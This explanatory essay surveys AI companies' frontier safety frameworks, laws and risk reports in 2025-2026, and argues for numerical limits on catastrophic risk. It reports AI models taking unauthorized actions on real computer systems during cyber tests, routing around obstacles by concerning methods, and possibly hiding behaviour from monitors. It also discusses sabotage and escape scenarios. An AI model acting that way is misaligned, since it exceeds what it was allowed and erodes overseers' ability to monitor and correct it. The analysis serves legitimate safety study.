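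Elon Musk's company xAI did publish numbers in its August 2025 framework. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lied in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty. These limits on test results are a poor measure of the chance of a catastrophe. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions and each rewording were an independent attempt, somebody who tried 14 rewordings would have a 51% chance of getting an answer, and somebody who tried 100 would have a more than 99% chance. The danger of a 5% rate also depends on whether the answers are useful and whether one good answer is enough to cause harm.

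In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside researchers Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or defined the level of AI ability at which they would stop development.

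The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, before the 2026 revisions, and not whether they followed it. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. For example, a framework loses marks for having no numerical tolerance, which is a fault only if such a number would be useful. Still, the 52% figure is hard to attribute to an impossible standard, because each part of the standard was something at least one company had already done.

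### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy contained the clearest promise, which was that the company would not train or deploy a model unless its safeguards kept the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

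The lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful governments, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover the company's own staff, including the chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

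Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also plans for its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outside volunteers do. These are serious measures, but they don't specify a level of safety, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

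Anthropic wrote that it feared pausing alone while careless rivals set the pace, a situation that had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly emphasizes that the whole field would have to adopt its strongest security level, which it recommends for models that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic's revision stands out mainly because the company had promised more.

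Two commitments to delay survive, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

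Suppose three rivals are close behind Anthropic, and only two of them are careful. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. This is probably the most likely situation in a competitive industry, and the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait. A revision in April clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should, but doesn't require it to.

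Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks of its models acceptable. Now it must explain in regular Risk Reports whether the models' benefits to the world justify their risks. The FDA makes the same kind of judgment about drugs, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't earn money from the products it approves. However, Anthropic commits to sharing the full reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument.

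The change also helps people outside the company, because it makes Anthropic more likely to report risk candidly. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to conclude that its risk was acceptable or stop, which gave it a strong reason to find the risk acceptable. The new policy is a weaker barrier to release, since it lets the company admit that a model poses a high risk and release the model anyway. Anthropic has promised to say when it sees significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own models add little to the total.

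### When competitors' models count

Companies use the fixed baselines described earlier to decide whether a model is dangerous, but competitors' models can still affect the later decision about whether to release it. Suppose a new model makes an attack ten times as likely to succeed as it was in 2021, but only 5% more likely than with a rival's model already on sale. The model crosses the threshold and needs safeguards, but reviewers who consider marginal risk may decide that fairly weak ones are enough.

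Google openly allows its reviewers to conclude that a new release adds little risk if another public model has similar abilities and few safeguards. They may also accept weaker protection against model theft than Google recommends if that protection matches what other companies use for similar models.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the policy could extend even to a model with a "critical" risk, and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything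 above "medium".

Anthropic also requires more explanation than the others. If the industry's total risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by its own contribution being small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Meta's thresholds include no such rule, but their wording is open to interpretation. A model can count as Critical if deploying it would "uniquely enable" an attack that Meta can't prevent with safeguards. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, a reviewer could argue that Meta's did not do so uniquely. Meta would still have to treat the model as High and reduce the risk before deployment.

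Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay a release in the meantime.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

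A company that signs this chapter has to define in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally uses measurable tiers, which it must describe by a model's abilities, and it can choose to add estimates of risk. It also has to leave a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a template for safety frameworks with a section headed "Risk acceptance determination" (METR, 2025).

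The European rules therefore require a risk limit but let each company choose it. Applicants under the new American reactor rules have similar freedom, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve their choice. AI developers in Europe need no approval before a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

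California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce such risks and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework.

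California's law defines how large a catastrophe is but sets no maximum probability for one. Its only reference to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". A developer that honestly published a 1% yearly risk of such a catastrophe, and followed its own framework, would not break the law by releasing the model. The British limit for industrial accidents of almost the same size does include a maximum frequency.

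A single probability would fit this definition badly, however, because the definition covers both an attack that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone. Companies already use several definitions. OpenAI's legal document sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths, while its Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the legal document as an application of it. Anthropic also handles the legal definitions in separate documents, so that its main policy can focus on threats to the whole world.

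New York came closer to setting a legal limit on risk. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A court could then have decided whether a particular risk was too high, much as British judges can under the "reasonably practicable" standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't include the ban.

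## How have AI developers decided about actual models in 2026?

Neither California nor the European Union sets a maximum probability of catastrophe for an AI model, so in 2026 the developers of the most capable models decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic rated its own risks in February, April and August, and METR reviewed several of its assessments. OpenAI released models that it had put in its most dangerous category for cyberattacks.

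### Four ratings in February

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the policy that replaced the company's promise to keep its own risks acceptable. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and rates four ways a global catastrophe could come about. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Risk | Rating | Main reasons |
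|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organization that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, plus monitoring |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | "Very low" | The model is far from able to do this fully |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Filters block dangerous answers from the stronger models |
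| Better-resourced groups make new weapons of this kind | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The model can't yet help such groups enough |

None of these ratings comes with a probability. The closest figure is for severity. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, for example by raising its chance from 2% to 3%. It describes the chance of such sabotage only as "very low but not negligible", which readers can take to mean very different probabilities.

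Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to deploy AI where it is especially useful, make safety practices practical and inform the world about AI. The description of these benefits takes up about four pages, while the final comparison with the risks takes up less than one.

Without a number, nobody outside the company can check the result. Suppose an attack with a new biological weapon would kill 50 million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths if "low" means a 0.1% chance, and 500 if it means 0.001%. The benefits have to be worth more than that toll. A technology that speeds up medical research might meet that requirement in either case, but its benefits would have to be 100 times larger at 0.1% than at 0.001%.

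The benefit of remaining a leading developer is also hard to limit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. If he is right, a release that keeps Anthropic at the frontier has a large benefit regardless of what the model does for its users. The argument would favor release most strongly when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most likely to cut corners.

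Amodei points to costly choices that Anthropic has made, including strict biological filters, support for California's law and a delay to its Mythos model. These choices are good evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety, but weaker evidence for the benefit it claims, which depends on rivals becoming more careful as a result.

### A more capable model in April

Mythos Preview was a larger advance than Anthropic's usual releases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk of harmful autonomous action "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic studied the model's behavior to assess whether it would attempt a harmful action, and examined its own monitoring and security to assess whether an attempt would succeed.

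Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning its behavior came closest to what the company intended. But it still sometimes used concerning methods to get around obstacles, and its greater skill made it better at doing so. Staff also let it work more independently. If a new model attempted harm half as often per task as the old one but did four times as many tasks, it would make twice as many attempts.

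Anthropic gave less weight than before to the clean record of earlier models, because Mythos Preview differed from them so much. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these were dangerous yet, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Three days after publishing the assessment, it clarified that its staff had stress-tested only one key component of the system that monitors training.

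Because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers, it left two dangers it had considered in February out of its assessment, sabotage inside other AI developers and sabotage inside governments. The other six dangers mainly concerned what the model might do inside Anthropic, where staff were already using it heavily for programming and other work, so restricting the release did little to reduce them. For this kind of risk, the decision to let employees use a model matters at least as much as the decision to sell it.

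### Why the rating rose in August

On 14 August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It chose the higher one because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

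Anthropic had disclosed three of these on 30 July. Claude models had been told during tests that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had connected them to the internet, and they had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its own tests. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, so a faulty connection can't explain those actions.

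The higher rating looks right, even if the original argument had no identifiable mistake, because the incidents showed that Anthropic could be wrong for months about what its models were doing. Without that, the first three incidents would be a fairly weak reason to raise the rating, since the models had grounds to believe that nothing they attacked was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

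Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review the draft. The model's review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company" and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair, The Next Web reports, and published the review. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but its criticisms of its own developer deserve more attention than the rest of its review.

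The August report also corrected one of February's ratings. For 11 months, the filters against biological weapons had been off on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers evaluated Anthropic's models. The workers had about 133 million exchanges with the models. February's analysis had left out these platforms, and Anthropic now thinks the chemical and biological risk at that time was "low" rather than "very low".

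An AI model searched the exchanges and flagged 1,197 records as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from workers testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the rest, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did no harm, provided that the automated search worked. But the "very low" rating had relied partly on the filters, and it was wrong, as Fukushima's was, because the analysts had overlooked a route around the protection. Anthropic said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

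Anthropic also redefined its threshold for new weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, whereas the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new definition. The narrower threshold may better match the danger Anthropic has in mind, but its models may well have crossed the old one, so the change made a difference to actual models.

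### Three factors

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the misalignment argument as a series of claims. The risk from each kind of misalignment is the product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic does not publish numbers for these, so the following ones are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, a 10% chance that such a flaw would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 30% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is

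0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

If each factor is really twice as large, the risk is 0.04 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.0048, or 0.48%, which is eight times the original estimate because the three errors multiply.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to three kinds of misalignment, and its claims about them are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
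|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, staff have seen it | Low | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | "Very unlikely" | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Judged together with harm | Expected harm is low | "Likely" |

Probabilities expressed in words are particularly hard to multiply, because each one adds its own ambiguity. For the second row, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000, assume a 10% chance of catastrophe, and take "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards work 80% of the time. That gives 0.002%. Another might take "very unlikely" to mean 10%, assume that catastrophe is certain, and take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which gives 4%. The second answer is 2,000 times the first, although both readings are reasonable.

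The three factors also all depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding harmful behavior from the company's tests and monitoring. If that claim is false, staff could have missed a dangerous flaw, and the safeguards would be less likely to catch its effects. The factors could then all be much higher, perhaps 20%, 30% and 90%, which multiply to a risk of 5.4%.

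If there is a 1% chance that the assumption is false, the overall risk in the invented example is 0.99 × 0.06% + 0.01 × 5.4%, or about 0.11%. If the chance is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.33%. New doubts about the assumption can therefore triple the estimated risk even if the main argument stays the same. That is a good reason for Anthropic to have raised its rating while still believing that its arguments supported the lower one. Among the limitations of its analysis, Anthropic lists the possibility that models hide more than the company believes.

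Splitting the risk into factors is still better than giving a single verdict. Reviewers who disagree with "low" can say which factor they think is wrong, and Anthropic can find out which safeguard would reduce the overall risk most.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of these arguments and usually accepts Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the reasons for them. In May it found that the evidence did not adequately support February's "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's deeper objection was that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of the work.

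METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do such research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed on the original evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be right, but the company reached it before it had good grounds, which is a poor way to decide about a product that could do irreversible harm.

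In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed August's "low" rating for misalignment, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

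They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence if the methods would often miss a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that if it were, the company would still call it "low" 80% of the time. If the company always says "low" when the risk is low, that verdict reduces the chance of a high risk only from 10% to about 8%.

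An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each new model, and it is getting harder to make. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. From this and other evidence, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic said in August that its own most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in capability.

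In November METR examined the risks from automated research again, this time with extensive access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

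METR measured the speedup separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling, which is in the middle of that range, so it is unclear whether the company has reached it. It would therefore make sense to treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI has sometimes done with its own.

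Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic also had the right to block the October review altogether, but it didn't do so and removed nothing. In November, too, METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it reported what kinds of evidence were missing. This is much better than no outside review. But the factories in Gujarat polluted less when someone else chose and paid their auditors, and Anthropic still controls what its reviewers can publish. The trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but had not done so by August.

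### Keeping Model 2 inside the company

The August report disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, but it did not give danger as the reason. It told Axios that it trains many "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them, according to the news site's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

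Model 2 therefore provides little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a dangerous model that it wanted to sell. Even without a release, staff were using the model heavily for programming, generating data and other work, although it had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public launch. Keeping it inside the company protected the public from misuse by customers but did not address the main misalignment scenarios, in which a model sabotages research or escapes control from inside the company.

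### The pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment first. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, staff would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

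Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks it should, and it appears to have done so here. The three measures address different risks. Stopping releases limits misuse by customers. Postponing the training run gives engineers time to prepare before a more capable model exists, since theft or sabotage could then do harm even before its release. Only the 14-day wait directly targets AI speeding up its own development.

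Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, so much of the progress that the training run depends on need not stop.

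The delay gives the world almost no extra time, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its protections, which the estimate doesn't measure. Six weeks of work would be worth a great deal if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe from the next model from 0.5% to 0.4%. The delay should therefore be judged by what the engineers get done before January. The pause in releases is easier to defend because Anthropic can end it at any time but could not undo an attack that a customer had carried out with a new model's help.

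### OpenAI's "Critical" models

OpenAI decided differently about a danger it rated much more severely. In August it slowed the release of Astra because of a possible "Critical" cyber rating, which it later confirmed. It has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which it rates Critical.

The rating did not forbid this, because OpenAI's framework lets a Critical model go ahead if the company's leaders judge its safeguards sufficient. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August dealt with the danger during development. A public release also has to rely on safeguards that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because OpenAI has rated the model Critical and so can't argue that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

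On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported the two models' results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost of an attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 60 attempts.

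The test probably overstates what the models could do against a well-run company. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute still thinks the result supports the Critical rating. It had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the test measured inherent risk and did not show how much of that risk remains when a customer uses the released product.

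With models this capable, the risk depends almost entirely on how often the safeguards fail. Suppose that 10,000 people a year try to use a model to break into companies, that all of them would succeed without safeguards, and that 1 successful break-in in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. If the safeguards stop 999 attackers out of 1,000, ten get through and the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1%. If they stop 9,999 out of 10,000, the risk is about 0.1%. Developers' descriptions are rarely precise enough to tell these cases apart. Anthropic, for instance, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on its own Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which would fit either figure.

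OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "low" also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's label describes a model's abilities, whereas Anthropic's describes the risk that remains after safeguards. The same model could deserve both, so the labels alone don't show that OpenAI released a more dangerous model than Anthropic did.

A serious argument for releasing such models is that defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. But installing the repairs takes time, and an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet fixed. This is a reason to start with a limited group of customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and open access to everyone later.

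## Should AI developers adopt a numerical limit on catastrophic risk?

A developer that calls its risk "low" could mean 0.001% or 1% a year, so outsiders can't tell whether a release met the company's own standard. With a numerical limit, the company or a regulator would state in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given catastrophe, then compare each model's estimated risk with it. No developer is close to doing this now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% for defining a tolerance that outsiders could verify.

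### What a limit would do

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose the limit first. A risk model then connects the limit, the AI model's abilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards, so that any two determine the third. If the limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of some attack, and a model without safeguards would create a 2% chance, the safeguards must remove 95% of the risk. If the next model would create a 10% chance, they must remove 99%. A developer whose best safeguards remove only 97% has to hold that model back or admit that it tolerates a 0.3% chance. Developers that publish no limit still accept some level of risk, but outsiders can't work out that level from their choice of safeguards.

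Most of this work can happen before the final training run, when the company has no finished product to sell. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance prevents executives from deciding afterward that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A limit would also help a company divide its safety budget. A company that uses only capability thresholds might unknowingly accept a 1% risk from biological weapons while spending heavily to cut a similar cyber risk from 0.02% to 0.01%.

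*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is a harsher criticism. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it in their own names. The paper examined five frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. The three writers want companies to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability. If critics disputed the estimates, that would be "the whole point", because the companies would have to defend them.

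Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so they expect honest estimates to count against further development. The case for publishing estimates doesn't depend on that belief, because a company that thinks its risk is one in a million would also benefit from showing why.

### Why the estimates might not be good enough

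Aviation and nuclear regulators can check many of the inputs to their risk estimates against decades of equipment failures. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Their estimates also have to account for attackers who, unlike failing equipment, look for ways around safeguards. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

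A precise figure can hide all this uncertainty, and a company under pressure can influence the figure. Suppose a developer's limit is 0.2% a year. Its analysts' middle estimate is 0.1%, and they are 90% sure that the risk is between 0.01% and 1%. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 0.27%, so the model meets the limit only if the company uses the middle estimate instead of the mean. The company therefore has to set both the limit and the method of calculation in advance, and the mean is the right choice for expected harm.

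Risk also changes after release, as people find new uses for a model or connect it to new tools. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes continually estimating risk from how a system behaves, with a "risk budget" that limits how much each component may contribute. This would catch some changes that a single check before release would miss, but it can't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still unreliable. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. The limits would also inform release decisions, but not settle them. For example, an estimate above the limit could trigger further tests, or require the company to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. This approach is sensible because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five might cause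 an unnecessary review, or fail to prompt a necessary one, but the capability thresholds would still apply.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

Researchers have begun to build the risk models that a limit would need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. Analysts choose an attack scenario, break it into measurable parts, and estimate the damage without AI. They then choose tests that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how each test result would change each part, and combine the answers in a computer simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the total.

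For cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 25%, the attempts per group by 60%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, the expected damage rises to $36 million. A developer that looked only at the chance of success would see a 50% increase, even though the expected damage had more than tripled.

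*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and AI models simulating experts estimated it for all nine. With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose for seven kinds of attack, most for simple phishing. It fell for espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the models' estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers.

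The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The human experts' estimates of total damage were so skewed that their mean was higher than at least three quarters of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They are right, because a tenfold disagreement could put the same model well above or well below a limit. The results also describe average yearly losses, so they are of little use for judging the chance of one enormous attack.

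The exercise is still useful because it shows where the experts disagree and produces predictions that people can check. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber losses tenfold and reported losses barely change, somebody has to find out why. A forecast that AI will "significantly" help attackers is too vague to check this way.

Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of breach reports, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert predicted a fivefold rise in epidemic risk. That rise amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, but the forecast rests on the experts' judgment.

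Researchers can test parts of that judgment. The company Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills, and forecasters tried to predict the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the chance of such an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. The trial could check their forecasts about laboratory skill, but not how much greater skill would raise the chance of an epidemic, which matters most for a limit.

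### If only one developer stops

Even with good estimates, a developer might reject a binding limit because its competitors would continue without one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, warns that a fixed standard could put developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

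Suppose, for illustration, that two developers are racing to build a very powerful system, and whichever finishes first determines the risk for everyone. The risk of catastrophe is 1% if the careful developer wins and 3% if the careless one does. If the careful developer has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%. If it drops out, the careless developer wins and the risk is 3%, so under these assumptions the careful developer lowers the risk by staying in the race.

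But the careful developer's presence may also make the careless one hurry. If the careless developer skips safety tests to keep up, and its risk rises from 3% to 5%, the overall risk becomes 3.4%, higher than the 3% if the careful developer had stopped. Continuing and stopping are equally risky when the careless developer's risk rises to about 4.3%. A company that uses the competition argument should therefore estimate both how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its own progress speeds them up.

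Every developer can make this argument at once. If five companies each continue because they believe they are the safest, at least four are mistaken, and each one's decision to continue gives the others a reason to do the same. A company could address part of the problem by promising to stop at a 0.1% risk if its main rivals accepted the same limit and let outsiders check their estimates. Rivals can match this promise more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

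Competition is also a much weaker reason for keeping an estimate secret than for refusing to stop. A company that published a high risk estimate might lose customers to one that published nothing, but a law requiring every developer to publish its estimate would remove most of that disadvantage.

### Small additions to a growing risk

Marginal risk raises a similar problem. The case for using it is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Withholding it would deprive users of some benefit and hardly slow an attacker. However, people can retrain a downloaded model to weaken its protections, so comparing it with existing alternatives on the day of release may miss some of the risk it adds.

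The larger difficulty is that each developer can add little risk even when all of them together add a lot. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% if no sufficiently capable model is available, and 1% if there is at least one. Three developers release such models. Withdrawing any one model would leave the chance at 1%, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they have added 0.9 percentage points.

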